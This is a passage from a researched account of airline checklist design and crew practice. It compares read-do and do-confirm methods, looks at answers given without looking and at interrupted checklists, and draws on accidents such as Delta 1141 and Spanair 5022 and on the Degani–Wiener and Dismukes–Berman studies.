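Degani and Wiener borrowed the idea of tight coupling from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a tightly coupled system, such as a chemical plant, processes follow one another with little slack, so people have little time to correct a mistake before its effects spread. In a loosely coupled system, such as a post office, work can wait without changing the result. A checklist becomes tightly coupled when the crew reads it while entering the runway, because they have to fit it between the controller's instructions, landing traffic and their own preparations for takeoff. It otherwise seems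 loosely coupled, since the crew can stop at any line and wait.

In one ASRS report, a captain began the takeoff while the flight engineer was still trying to get the final loading figures. The crew finished the before-takeoff list 10 knots below V1, the speed above which a crew must continue the takeoff. If an item had been wrong, they would have had a second or two to find it and stop. A crew that finds the same error near the gate can correct it while the aircraft is standing still.

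The checklist on Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, a Boeing 727, shows how the order of items can delay an important check. Crews often saved fuel by taxiing with an engine shut down and starting it near the runway. Delta's card put the flaps item in a short final part of the taxi list, after the list for this delayed engine start, so a crew that delayed the engine also delayed the flaps check. At Dallas-Fort Worth, the crew began starting the third engine when they believed they were fourth in line for takeoff. Within 15 seconds, the tower cleared them to taxi onto the runway and wait.

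The NTSB heard a distinct change on the cockpit voice recording from that point on. It concluded that the flight engineer and first officer apparently felt they had to hurry through the remaining items to avoid a delay on the runway. They still read the flaps item and gave the normal answer, although the flaps were retracted. The item's late position probably contributed to this hurried check. They might not have looked more carefully at the gate, though, because unhurried pilots can also answer a familiar item without looking.

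Air New Orleans put its critical item last on the before-takeoff checklist, where it was easiest to miss. The crew of its BAe Jetstream 31, a small turboprop, had to push the RPM levers, which set engine speed, fully forward just before takeoff, but they did not do it. The captain had 47 hours on the type and the first officer had 15, but both had considerable experience on another turboprop, the Beechcraft 99, in which pilots set the levers before taxiing. The NTSB concluded that, with a controller pressing them to hurry, the two may have fallen back on the older habit and started the takeoff believing the levers were already set.

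The omission may have other explanations. The captain testified that he had advanced the levers himself, although company procedure gave the task to the pilot who was not flying. If so, he left the first officer out of a step meant to involve both of them. The repeated changes to the list may also have confused the crew. Timing limits how early a critical item can go. The crew had to advance the levers just before takeoff, so the airline could have moved the item up the before-takeoff list but not back to the gate.

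Crews have more freedom over when to check the flaps, because they can set and check them long before the aircraft reaches the runway. Degani and Wiener recommended completing the taxi list as close to the gate as possible, and as far as possible from active runways and adjacent taxiways. This helps prevent mistakes in taxiing as well as in the checklist. One captain reported that he mistook an active runway for the parallel taxiway while he and his copilot were both busy with the pre-takeoff checklist. He was about to turn onto it when he saw another aircraft switch on its lights and begin its takeoff, and he stopped just short of the runway as it passed.

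Airlines can also loosen the coupling on the approach to land. One company did not let its crews call the landing checklist complete until the flaps were in their final position, so some crews were still working on it 500 feet above the height at which they had to decide whether to land. Another company counted the checklist as complete once the first stage of the leading-edge flaps was out, which freed the pilots from the checklist for the last part of the approach. This was sensible because a crew is unlikely to land without noticing that the flaps are retracted.

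Schedules and fuel prices work in the opposite direction. In the field study, one captain repeatedly put off starting an engine until late in the taxi, even with plenty of fuel and almost no queue. He then had to steer, look for landing traffic and start the engine at the same time, and asked the first officer to do part of the start. The company that ran the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* put similar pressure on its crews. Before the ferry capsized, a manager at Zeebrugge had written that sailing late was unacceptable and that ships should leave 15 minutes early.

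### Checking killer items twice

Checking early also has a weakness, because the correct setting may change afterward. The flap angle depends on the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway, among other things. If the wind shifts, or the crew accepts a takeoff from partway along the runway to avoid a queue, the pilots may have to recalculate the angle. A first officer who expects a change may wait to move the flap handle, as the NTSB suggested may have happened at Detroit.

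Degani and Wiener's solution was to repeat one or two killer items, such as flaps and trim, on two task-checklists. The crew sets and checks them early in the ground phase and checks them again before takeoff. The first officer doesn't have to wait for the final runway before setting them, because he can correct the settings later. Repeating the items also partly meets the NTSB's 1969 recommendation, and the crew still has the early check if it has to rush the one just before takeoff.

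They warned against repeating much more than this. Several airlines duplicated items for safety, often on lists that were already long and detailed. The duplicates may prevent an occasional omission, but too much repetition can make crews less careful with the whole list. A crew checking the flaps a second time also expects to find them set, so the second check is likely to catch less than the first.

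## Read-do and do-confirm

After choosing a checklist's items and their order, an airline has to decide whether pilots set the controls before or while they read the list. In do-confirm, which Northwest used, pilots set the controls in a flow and then check them against the list. In read-do, they read each item and carry it out before going on to the next. The two methods are easiest to compare on a single item, such as setting the flaps on a DC-9-82 to the 11 degrees it needs for takeoff.

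Under do-confirm, the crew goes through five steps:

1. The first officer moves the flap handle to 11 degrees as part of his flow, without reading anything.
2. He finishes the flow, and the captain calls for the taxi checklist.
3. One pilot reads out "flaps".
4. Both pilots look at the handle and the dial.
5. The other pilot answers with the setting he sees, "eleven".

Under read-do, there are three:

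1. One pilot reads out "flaps" while the handle is still at zero.
2. The other moves the handle to 11 degrees and watches the dial until the flaps get there.
3. He answers "eleven", and the first pilot reads the next item.

The names of the two methods are confusing, partly because the spoken exchange can sound the same in both. Degani and Wiener called do-confirm the "challenge-response" method and read-do the "do-list" method. Aviation International News, a trade publication, uses the same names in *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023). But BCA's *Checklist Discipline* (2018), an article for business pilots, uses "challenge/response" to mean read-do, as does CFI Notebook's *Checklist Usage In Aviation*, a guide for student pilots. Most writers use the phrase for the spoken exchange itself, which either method can include. The FAA calls do-confirm "do-verify"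 and read-do "challenge-do-verify", according to Aviation Week's *'Do-Verify' vs. 'Challenge-Do-Verify'*.

### Two kinds of redundancy

Degani and Wiener distinguished two kinds of backup in a checklist. Configuration redundancy comes from setting the controls first and checking them separately afterwards. Mutual redundancy comes from one pilot checking another. Do-confirm offers both. Read-do has no configuration redundancy because the pilot looks at each control only while setting it, but it can still have mutual redundancy if the pilot holding the card watches.

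A crew can lose both kinds at once. In 1983 both engines of a Republic Airlines DC-9-82 stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah. The climb checklist required the crew to switch on the centre fuel tank's pumps shortly after takeoff, and the pilot who was not flying read and answered that list alone. A knob had come off the autopilot during the takeoff, and the distracted captain called for the list earlier than usual. The first officer completed each item as he came to it, while also retracting the flaps and changing radio frequency. He later wrote that he might have left the centre pumps off. The main tanks in both wings were empty, but the centre tank held enough fuel to finish the flight. The crew switched on every pump during the emergency descent, the engines restarted by 12,200 feet, and the aircraft diverted safely to Las Vegas.

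Mutual redundancy requires both pilots to be free to look. One airline wanted its captains to stand at the cockpit door and say goodbye to passengers, so first officers had to do most of the secure-aircraft checklist alone. Checking can also be harder in newer aircraft, where a pilot may have to call up the right page on a computer display to see how a system is set, instead of glancing at the engineer's panel.

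In the analysis of 93 lost airliners that Degani and Wiener cited in 1994, inadequate cross-checking by the second crew member ranked just behind deviation from procedure, at 26 per cent. The analysis includes only accidents, so it cannot show how many errors cross-checking caught on flights that landed safely.

### How much a second check is worth

Under do-confirm, the flaps stay wrong only if the pilot sets them wrongly and the check then misses the error. The chance of this is:

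P(left wrong) = P(set wrong) × P(check misses it, given that it is wrong)

The table applies this formula to 100,000 departures, using illustrative numbers rather than flight data. "Set wrong" includes forgetting to move the handle. The read-do row assumes that the pilot makes fewer errors than he would from memory because the printed item prompts him, and it leaves out any help from the second pilot.

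| Method | Flaps set wrong | Errors the check misses | Flaps left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-confirm, careful check | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Do-confirm, pilot half-assumes the flaps are set | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Do-confirm, pilot answers from expectation alone | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Read-do, no separate check | 30 | none made | 30 |

Do-confirm is far safer than read-do when the check is careful, even though the pilot makes more errors when he sets the flaps from memory. With these figures, read-do becomes safer once the check misses more than 30 per cent of those errors. A pilot who checks his own work and expects to find it correct may miss far more than that.

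The two failures can also share a cause, such as haste. Suppose one departure in ten is hurried. On a calm departure, the pilot sets the flaps wrongly once in 10,000 times and the check misses 1 per cent of errors. On a hurried one, he sets them wrongly once in 100 times and the check misses half. In 100,000 departures, the crews would set the flaps wrongly about 109 times and fail to catch about 50 of these errors. Using the average miss rate for all departures, 5.9 per cent, would give an estimate of only about six uncaught errors. That estimate is too low because nearly all the errors happen on hurried departures, when the check misses half of them.

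A shared expectation can cause both steps to fail, as in one ASRS report. On a 95-degree day, a crew whose aircraft was near its maximum weight calculated that they could take off only with the flaps at 5, instead of the usual 1. Both pilots acknowledged this, but then both set the speeds for flaps 1. They set the flaps to 1 and confirmed "1" on the takeoff checklist. Halfway down the runway, the reporting pilot realised the mistake and moved the flap handle. The checklist reply matched the flap setting, so a careful look at the dial would not have revealed the error. The crew needed to compare the setting with the figure they had just calculated.

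A second person may not provide an independent check either. In another ASRS report, a first officer forgot to read out the flaps item and took off with the flaps up. The captain said that they were behind schedule and that he had become "a little complacent" with such a competent colleague. His trust was reasonable, but it made him less likely to catch the error. The check is strongest when the second pilot looks for himself and compares what he sees with the required setting. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), an advisory document for airlines, recommends something similar for programming the flight computers, with one pilot entering the data and another independently confirming it.

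The formula covers only the moment of the check. On the Pan American 707 that crashed in Alaska in 1968, the first officer lowered the flaps before taxi, but the captain raised them so ground crews could de-ice the aircraft. The flaps item was on the before-taxi list but not the before-takeoff list, so the crew had no later check to catch the change.

### Where each method suits

Airlines mostly use do-confirm for routine preparation because it is quick. Each pilot can complete a flow while the other is busy, and they need to work together only when they read the list. The list can also be much shorter than the flow. According to the FAA, it usually includes only the flow's most critical items and items that show the pilots did the flow correctly. For example, if all the engine readings are normal, a crew can infer that they completed the start sequence, so one item covers many actions.

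AIN describes a similar shortcut on modern aircraft, where a correctly set overhead panel shows no lights. A crew can check the whole panel by confirming that it is dark. This saves time, but it reveals only errors that would turn on a light. A pilot who forgets a step that is neither on the list nor linked to a light has no second chance to notice it.

Read-do suits procedures in which the order of the steps matters or the pilot has no practised flow to rely on. It also lets an organisation dictate exactly how pilots set up the aircraft. Degani and Wiener found that airlines which combined the methods generally used read-do for engine start, after takeoff and securing the aircraft, and do-confirm for the rest of the flight. Engine start is the clearest case for read-do because its steps have the most rigid order. The military also used read-do widely on several types of transport aircraft,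 with a device that scrolled the list past a marker line.

Emergencies are the clearest case for read-do. Crews rarely practise them, so they can't rely on habit to remember a long sequence of steps. The steps may also depend on what the crew finds, such as whether a warning light is on, and some can't be undone. If a pilot shuts down the wrong engine from memory, reading the correct step afterwards won't restore the lost thrust. The FAA advises writers of procedures to put conditions before actions and to draw attention to irreversible steps before the pilot takes them, which only helps if the pilot reads each step before acting.

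Some emergencies leave no time to read a checklist. Austin Peay State University's *Checklist Usage*, written for its flight students, advises carrying out certain urgent actions from memory and consulting the checklist once the aircraft is stable. This puts a short do-confirm sequence inside an otherwise read-do procedure. The FAA advises airlines to avoid such memory items where possible. If a procedure must have them, it should have fewer than three, and none should require choosing between alternatives.

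### How each method fails

Read-do is slow because both pilots have to be in their seats for the whole list, which has to cover almost every control. Interruptions are also more dangerous than under do-confirm. If a pilot resumes one line too far down, he never sets the skipped control, and no later check will reveal the mistake. Under do-confirm, he would usually have set that control already during his flow.

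The difference also matters if a crew never starts the list. With do-confirm, the aircraft is still ready for takeoff if the first officer remembered his flow, but with read-do, the flaps stay retracted unless somebody notices. The crew of Northwest 255 used do-confirm and crashed because the flow and the list both failed during the same taxi.

Do-confirm depends on the pilot's memory and on a check made when he already believes everything is correct. Pilots working through a long list can also slip into read-do by setting controls as they read. Degani and Wiener saw this with simple switches, such as those for the lights, the transponder and the heaters that keep ice off the airspeed probes.

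Leaving an item until the checklist calls for it saves time, and a late light switch rarely matters. But Degani and Wiener warned that the habit could easily spread to critical items. If a crew does this with the flaps, it loses the separate check that they are set. Managers may still see the list as a backup, because the card and the spoken replies have not changed. The list also has too few items to work as a read-do list, since its designers assumed that the pilots had already completed their flows.

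### What regulators advise

The FAA's guidance on airline procedures favours do-confirm for normal operations and states that a checklist "should not be depended upon to initiate a change in aircraft configuration". Instead, airlines should tie each change to an event in the flight, for example by lowering the landing gear when the aircraft meets the radio beam that guides its descent to the runway. The flying pilot should order the change, and the pilot who makes it should acknowledge the order. This gives the crew a spoken cross-check when they set the control and another when they read the list. In 1987, Northwest's captains had only the second cross-check.

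OGHFA's *Normal Checklists and Crew Coordination*, a briefing note on human factors for aircraft operators, gives similar advice. It describes normal checklists as a way to verify actions that pilots have already completed from memory.

The FAA's default for abnormal and emergency procedures is read-do. Its inspectors should not approve do-confirm for them unless the operator has substantial evidence that it works there, according to the handbook passage quoted in *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a briefing from the aviation safety company PRISM.

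Degani and Wiener cited no experiment that compared the two methods. In a fair test, the same crews would use both methods on the same items, with some deliberately set wrong, and researchers would record how many wrong settings remained and how long each list took. Without such a test, the case for either method rests mainly on reasoning and on what airlines have found workable.

Pilots disagree about which method to use for normal checklists. According to the BCA article, about half of pilots used read-do and half used flows, though this was only the writer's impression. Albright, in *Checklist Philosophy*, argues that the flow method is both less accurate and slower on the Gulfstream GIV, a business jet. His evidence is a case study of one aircraft type by an advocate of read-do, so it is weak evidence about airline crews with short lists and well-practised flows. He also argues that a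 read-do checklist would have saved at least seven lives when a GIV crashed at Hanscom Field, Massachusetts, in 2014. But he presents the same crash as an example of pilots skipping checklists entirely, and neither method would have helped such a crew.

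## Challenge and response: answers given without looking

Do-confirm works only if the pilots look at each control when its item comes up. Before landing, for example, one pilot reads the challenge, "landing gear". The other should respond "down, three green" only after seeing the three lights that show the wheels have locked in place, and the first pilot should look at them too. But a pilot can give the right response without looking, and a partner who only listens will not notice.

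Degani and Wiener saw crews depart from this exchange in several ways. Some pilots reading the checklist kept their eyes on the card while the other pilot answered. Pilots who were flying often replied as soon as they heard an item, without checking it, especially during the busy approach to land. Some checklist readers called out several items at once and got the answers back in a batch. Swain and Guttman had reported the same habit in nuclear plants, where operators carried out several steps and then ticked them off together.

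Some pilots seemed to distrust their own answers. They gave every response on the list and only then checked the panels to see whether they were right. Several interviewed pilots also ran through a private list from memory just before takeoff. These habits may catch an error, but they depend on memory and spare time, and a radio call can use up that time.

### Delta Air Lines Flight 1141

On the morning of 31 August 1988, a Delta Boeing 727 with 101 passengers and seven crew was taxiing for takeoff at Dallas-Fort Worth, bound for Salt Lake City. The Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1988) that NTSB documents indicated the pilots had broken federal rules by chatting with a flight attendant for 13 minutes just before takeoff. The captain, first officer and flight engineer were in a hurry when they reached the flaps item, which came late on Delta's checklist.

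The flight engineer read out "flaps", and the first officer answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light", giving the position of the flap handle, the reading on the flap dial and the state of the light that shows the slats are extended. This was the correct reply for takeoff, but the flaps and slats were retracted. The NTSB timed the exchange on the cockpit voice recorder and found less than one second between the challenge and the reply, which it said left little time to do what the reply required.

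*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a NASA study of airline crews at work, reports that a person must look at something for at least about 300 milliseconds to take it in properly. Three such glances take 0.9 seconds, not counting the time to move the eyes or begin to speak. The first officer therefore almost certainly did not check all three indications after he heard the challenge. He may have looked a little earlier, since he knew the item was coming, but then he must have misread the handle, the dial and an unlit light. The recording cannot show which happened.

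The answer came less than a minute before the crew was cleared for takeoff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Not Gonna Make It,’ Tape Shows Delta Pilot Said*. The takeoff warning did not sound. The NTSB's summary, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1988 — Aug 31, Delta Air Lines #1141 takeoff crash & fire*, describes a normal takeoff run until the main wheels left the ground, when the captain heard two explosions. The aircraft rolled violently, hit an antenna array beyond the runway and stopped about 3,200 feet past the runway's end. Fourteen people died and 94 survived. The captain told investigators that he should have applied full power much sooner. According to the documents, he waited nearly 20 seconds after the stall warning began.

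Investigators found both the flaps and their lever retracted. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Post-Crash Survey Faults Delta for Continued Cockpit ‘Lapses’* that all three cockpit crew members nevertheless said they were sure the flaps had been out. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but they may also have heard the right answer and believed it.

The NTSB voted four to one to blame the captain, the first officer and the failed takeoff warning, according to *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1989). It also held that Delta and the FAA had contributed. Delta had been lax in changing its procedures, checklists and training, and in checking its crews. After the crash, inspectors saw lapses of discipline and coordination in a small but significant share of the Delta cockpits they visited. The first officer's failure to check before answering may therefore have reflected ordinary practice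 in some cockpits as well as the hurry of that morning.

### Expectation and speed

Degani and Wiener argued that a pilot who repeats the same check many times builds up a mental model of it. The model lets him work faster and divide his attention, but it can also make him see what he expects instead of what is there. Many of the pilots they interviewed said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position, seen it as correct and answered that it was.

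In one ASRS report, a tow-bar broke during pushback because hydraulic pressure had reached the nose-wheel steering. A valve connecting two hydraulic systems was open, although the second officer had answered during the checklist that it was closed. The captain had told the ground crew that the system was depressurized. The switch and the pressure gauge would both have shown the problem. The pilot who reported the incident suggested that a crew looks at them before every departure and "may expect to see them closed and zero".

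Almost all the pilots interviewed agreed that a checklist often became an automatic routine, which some called "sing-song". Degani and Wiener compared this to a driver on a familiar road who realises that he has covered some distance without being aware of it. They believed that the pilot then replies from memory, without consciously perceiving the control. This plausibly explains what the pilots described, but nobody measured where they were looking.

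Dismukes and Berman distinguished between answering from memory and "looking without seeing". A pilot who answers from memory may recall moving the switch a minute ago during his flow, but he can easily confuse that memory with one from an earlier flight, which may have been only a few hours before. A pilot who looks without seeing turns his eyes to the switch but perceives it in the position he expects, particularly if his glance is brief. Telling pilots to look would help much more with the first problem than with the second.

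A pilot can also look at the wrong thing. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), a magazine article about the same research, begins with a pilot who hears "Pressurization?", looks at the landing altitude selector and answers "Set". The scene resembles the start of the 2005 Helios Airways accident. Maintenance staff had apparently left the cabin pressure control of a Boeing 737 in manual, and the pilots missed this during their preflight setup and on two checklists. They lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed away from Cyprus, and all 121 people on board died after it ran out of fuel.

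Speed makes all of these errors more likely. Laboratory research had shown that people make more errors when they respond faster, and Degani and Wiener applied this finding to pilots scanning a panel under time pressure. Pilots also speed up without time pressure, because practice makes a repeated task fast and fluent. Dismukes and Berman pointed out that reading a familiar list item by item feels cumbersome, so a pilot has to make a deliberate effort to stay slow.

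### How often checks go wrong on ordinary flights

The 1990 field study did not count these shortcuts. In the most complete lapse it recorded, two of the six 757 crews skipped their in-flight checklists. On those flights the card stayed in its slot from taxi to landing, and an approach chart covered the second copy on the control column.

Dismukes and Berman counted deviations from airlines' written procedures. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 flights at three airlines between 2005 and 2008 and noted every deviation he could see, however minor. He recorded 899, of which 194 concerned checklists. The last column of the table shows how many of these someone noticed and corrected.

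| Departure from checklist procedure | Times seen | Times caught |
|---|---|---|
| Did a do-confirm list as read-do | 48 | 1 |
| Answered without looking | 43 | 7 |
| Omitted an item, or did it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 6 |
| Began the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Recited the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Did not call for the list | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 194 | 28 |

The "answered without looking" row includes pilots who looked only after answering and pilots who gave a wrong answer, such as a captain who replied "on" when the air supply from the auxiliary power unit was off. The read-do row partly reflects checklist design. One airline's checklist repeated almost everything in the flow before it, so pilots may have found it simpler to set the controls as they read.

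About a third of the flights had no checklist deviations, while one had 13. Crews that made more deviations before takeoff also tended to make more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), which suggests that crews differ in their habits. Some of the difference may come from the observer, Berman, who recorded more deviations in the aircraft and procedures he knew best.

Dismukes and Berman stressed that crews carried out the vast majority of checks properly, and estimated that they deviated in well under 1 per cent of opportunities. One airline's lists called for 117 responses per flight. If that was typical, the 60 flights involved about 7,000 responses, and pilots gave about 6 in every 1,000 without looking. The true figure may be higher, because Berman judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads and could not tell whether they had taken in what they looked at.

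A low rate per response is only partly reassuring, because the check matters only when something is wrong. Berman saw crews set an aircraft system incorrectly 62 times, and someone caught the error in 32 of those cases (52 per cent). Some of the uncaught errors involved checklist items, so the crew had missed them both in the flow and on the list. The catch rate does not measure checklists alone, because many of the settings were probably on no list and pilots caught some errors by general watchfulness. Still, it is much closer to the rate for a check that misses half of all errors than for one that misses one in a hundred.

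In ten of the 13 cases in which a pilot did not call for a list, the other pilot spoke up, so crews skipped at most three whole lists in 60 flights. That looks better than the 1990 observations, but the two studies covered different airlines. Also, on 21 of Berman's flights, the airline and the pilots' union had written to the crews to explain the purpose of the study. Unlike the 1990 crews, these pilots knew what the observer was looking for and may have been more careful than usual.

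Checklist failures with serious consequences are rare, but they account for a noticeable share of serious accidents. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a task critical to the flight and the checklist did not catch it.

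### Wording, touch and a second pair of eyes

Many of the checklists Degani and Wiener examined accepted replies such as "set", "checked" or "completed". They recommended that replies state the actual position or value wherever possible. In one ASRS report, a tired crew, late at night, had left the landing speed in the autopilot's display instead of the takeoff speed. When the checklist reached airspeed, the pilots looked, saw an arrangement that seemed normal and answered "checked and set". They noticed the error during the takeoff run. The pilot who reported it wanted "what you see" replies, such as "altimeters 30.10", and argued that these take no longer to say.

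When a checklist reply must state a value, the pilot usually has to read the number first, and the other pilot can compare it with the gauge. The first officer on Delta 1141 gave a specific flap setting, but fifteen degrees was a familiar answer that he could give without looking. Stating a value probably helps most when the value changes from flight to flight, as fuel quantity does, and less when the setting is nearly always the same, as flap settings often are.

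Dismukes and Berman found a related weakness in items that cover several controls. On one list, "hydraulics" required pilots to look at gauges on the forward panel and pump switches overhead, but some looked only at the switches. Elsewhere, the single answer "checked" covered four pressurization switches and two readings. That airline later reworded the item, though Dismukes and Berman thought the new version still did not direct pilots to everything they had to check. They suggested splitting such items and giving each part its own reply, but acknowledged that this makes the list longer and gives the crew more items to miss. The observations are good evidence that pilots check compound items incompletely, but nobody tested the new wording.

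Controls also need consistent names. Manufacturers used "master lever", "start lever" and "engine switch" for the same control, so a pilot who changed aircraft had to learn a new term. One airline standardized the names across its manuals and checklists. Degani and Wiener also heard pilots say "fuel, we are OK" instead of the proper reply, and saw them raise a thumb to show that an item was done. After such a reply, the other pilot may miss an error, lose his place in the list or mistake the reply for ordinary conversation. An earlier analysis of aviation communication problems often found non-standard wording where information was lost or misunderstood. This association doesn't show how many errors standard wording would prevent.

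Touching the control is another way to make a pilot look. Degani and Wiener reasoned that the hand guides the eye to the right switch and keeps it from wandering. Berman watched a first officer point to each overhead switch as he called it out, which drew both pilots' attention to the panel. Some airlines use a similar method, known as "point and shoot", for altitude settings, in which one pilot points to the new altitude and the other confirms it aloud, sometimes pointing as well. A pilot can see his partner's hand on a control far more easily than he can tell what his partner has seen. To touch a flap handle, a pilot also has to reach to its actual position. These are reasons to expect a benefit, but neither study measured one.

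In Berman's observations, the other pilot usually noticed when nobody had called for a checklist, but someone caught only seven of the 43 answers given without looking. A missing checklist is noticeable because pilots expect to hear it at a familiar moment. An answer given without looking sounds like a real one, so the pilot reading the checklist can detect it only by looking up from the card.

Rank also affects what gets corrected. When captains were monitoring, they caught 27.9 per cent of the flying first officer's deviations of all kinds, while monitoring first officers caught 12.1 per cent of the captain's. Simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cited found that captains tended to correct errors with commands and first officers with hints. First officers were also less likely to speak up if doing so would make the captain lose face. Pilots of both ranks most often said they had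 stayed silent because they saw the error but thought it too minor to mention. The next most common reason was that they had not noticed it.

Some captains try to remove this hesitation by telling the first officer at the start of a trip that they expect to make mistakes and that his job is to point them out. Dismukes and Berman thought this an outstanding technique, but gave no figures on whether it worked. Flying together for longer may also reduce deviations in general. Crews on their first flight together made 22.4 deviations, against 14.2 for other crews. For checklist deviations alone, the difference was small (4.3 against 3.2) and not statistically significant.

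### Why the habit of looking fades

Bad aircraft handling is obvious at once, for example from a bounced landing, but a pilot who stops looking during checklists usually notices no consequence because the control was already set correctly. Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. In 460 cases, or 89 per cent, they could see no effect beyond a slight weakening of the safeguards. Only one answer given without looking on those flights put the aircraft in an undesired state.

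Suppose a pilot flies 500 departures a year and his flow leaves the flaps wrong once in 1,000 departures. A flaps check would then have an error to catch once every two years on average. If he answered the check without looking, nearly all his flights would go as before, and when an error did occur, the takeoff warning would normally sound. After enough uneventful flights, he can come to believe that a quick answer is good enough and lose the habit of looking without noticing.

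In the Gulfstream GIV crash that Albright discussed, at Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, on 31 May 2014, the pilots tried to take off with the gust lock engaged. The gust lock holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. The pilots had not moved the controls through their full range before takeoff, a required check that would have revealed the problem. All seven people on board died. Using recorded data from the jet's earlier flights, the NTSB found that the pilots had not made a complete control check before 98 per cent of their previous 175 takeoffs.

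The National Business Aviation Association, a trade body, later analysed recorded data from nearly 144,000 flights by business aircraft. Pilots had skipped the control check on about 2 per cent of flights and done only part of it on about 16 per cent. The Bedford pilots were therefore far outside normal practice, but incomplete checks were common. Recorded data avoids the influence of an observer in the cockpit, but it covers only checks that move something a recorder tracks, so it does not show whether a pilot looked at the flap dial.

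Schedules give pilots a reason to hurry a check that already seems pointless. In one ASRS report, a captain who was behind schedule on a very short stop rushed his crew. The flight engineer missed several checklist items, and they took off with the auxiliary power unit still running and several generators not connected. Degani and Wiener traced such pressure partly to the 1978 deregulation of US airlines, which increased competition, and to the government's published rankings of airline punctuality.

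Dismukes and Berman thought airlines were giving pilots conflicting instructions to work deliberately and to respond quickly to constant time pressure. If nobody comments on a rushed checklist during a check flight, pilots conclude that arriving on time matters more. When managers expect crews to bend a strict rule, pilots learn that other rules are flexible too.

Studies conflict on whether crews make more errors when running late. In an NTSB study of accidents attributed to crew error over 12 years, 55 per cent of the flights were running late, well above the share among flights without accidents. Berman found no significantly higher rate of deviations on late flights. But only 15 of his flights were late, and the number of deviations varied widely between flights, so a difference of less than about five per flight, a third of the average, would not have reached statistical significance.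 The comparison may also miss much of the effect of hurrying, since a crew can be on time because it hurried.

Pilots lack feedback on how well they check, and urging them to be more careful does not provide it. Dismukes and Berman suggested providing it in training, by programming simulators with faults that a careful check would catch, or by having an instructor quietly ask one pilot to make an error and see whether the other notices. Eye-tracking equipment could show pilots how long they had looked at each item. Two airlines had already replaced their traditional check flights with audits that focus on monitoring and checklist use.

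## Interrupted checklists and Spanair 5022

Checking each control carefully does not help with an item the crew never reaches. A crew may stop partway through a checklist to answer a radio call, wait for a fuel truck or deal with a fault, then resume at the wrong line or forget to resume at all. A paper card looks the same whether the crew has read all of it or none, so they cannot tell from the card that they missed something.

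Degani and Wiener wrote that the paper card's main disadvantage is that it has no pointer to separate finished items from unfinished ones. It also can't record items the crew has put off. Unless the crew marks its place in the checklist in some way, a pilot has to keep that place in short-term memory, which holds little and fades quickly, especially when people are talking. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent told them that any other activity can easily push it out of memory. A pilot who returns to the card has also probably read every line earlier the same day, so they all look familiar.

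In one ASRS report, a crew running late stopped the engine-start checklist to wait for fuel. A ramp agent and a passenger in the spare cockpit seat distracted them, and they never returned to the fuel item, the only mention of fuel on any of their checklists. During taxi the reporting pilot glanced at the gauges and thought they looked "about right". He realised what had happened when he looked again in cruise.

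A pilot can lose his place in a checklist even when he has planned where to pause, as happened on the Republic DC-9-82 whose engines both stopped over Utah in 1983. After the captain called early for the climb checklist, the first officer decided to read as far as the hydraulic pumps and wait there for the order to retract the flaps and slats. The order came sooner, just after he had completed the ignition item. He dealt with that and a radio call, then went on with the list "as I had planned", apparently skipping the fuel pump switches. Nothing in the cockpit showed him that he had stopped earlier in the list than he had planned.

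A checklist can itself interrupt other work. A 1979 NASA study by W. P. Monan examined 169 airline reports of distraction and attributed 22 of them to checklists. In all 22, the crew had put the checklist ahead of air traffic control requirements. Crews are usually advised to protect a checklist from interruption, but if they ignore the radio to do so, they may miss an instruction.

### What interruptions did to crews in a simulator

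Linde and Goguen, in *Checklist Interruption and Resumption* (1987), examined how 14 three-person crews handled interruptions while flying a Boeing 707 simulator from Phoenix to Los Angeles. At Los Angeles, a warning light suggested that the nose wheel had not locked down, while fog was closing the nearby airports. Airline manuals told pilots not to start a checklist until they had time to finish it, and to ignore the radio while reading. If they had to stop, the flying pilot was to call a hold by naming the next item, for example "hold the checklist at altimeters".

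Linde and Goguen counted every utterance between the call for a list and its end, including radio traffic, and calculated the share that belonged to the list. Six retired captains had separately watched videotapes of the flights and rated how safely each crew dealt with its situation. The share averaged 0.60 for the seven crews with the better ratings and 0.45 for the other seven. The number of interruptions per list did not differ between the two groups. Linde and Goguen concluded that the length of interruptions mattered and their number did not, perhaps because one long interruption burdens memory more than several short ones.

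This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.036), which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The scoring also left out anything said between a formal hold and the resumption. This raised the scores of crews that called holds, and both of those crews were in the better-rated half. On the other hand, Linde and Goguen excluded lists that crews began and never finished, and all but one of the crews that left lists unfinished were in the lower-rated half. Crews in difficulty may also have more to talk about. Linde and Goguen themselves considered the validity of the safety rating uncertain.

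The study is more useful as a record of what crews did. Under the manual, the flying pilot was supposed to resume an interrupted list, but the flight engineer did so in 63 per cent of cases. Two-pilot aircraft have no flight engineer to bring the crew back to the list. Crews kept reading through 37 radio transmissions and stopped for 15. They rarely interrupted the after-start list, which they read on the ground, so Linde and Goguen left it out of their main comparison.

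Crews handle most interruptions without harm. Hazlehurst's *The Cockpit as Multiple Activity System* models how a Boeing 727 crew carried out its before-takeoff checklist and identifies mechanisms that tolerate interruption. An interruption leads to an accident only if the crew skips an item and then misses it at every later check.

### Madrid, 20 August 2008

Spanair Flight 5022 was bound from Madrid to Gran Canaria with 166 passengers and six crew. The aircraft was a DC-9-82, the same type as Northwest 255. The main source is *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, which Spain's civil aviation accident commission (CIAIAC) approved in July 2011. The captain, aged 39, had about 8,500 flying hours, and colleagues described him as meticulous about procedures. The first officer, aged 31, had about 1,300 hours.

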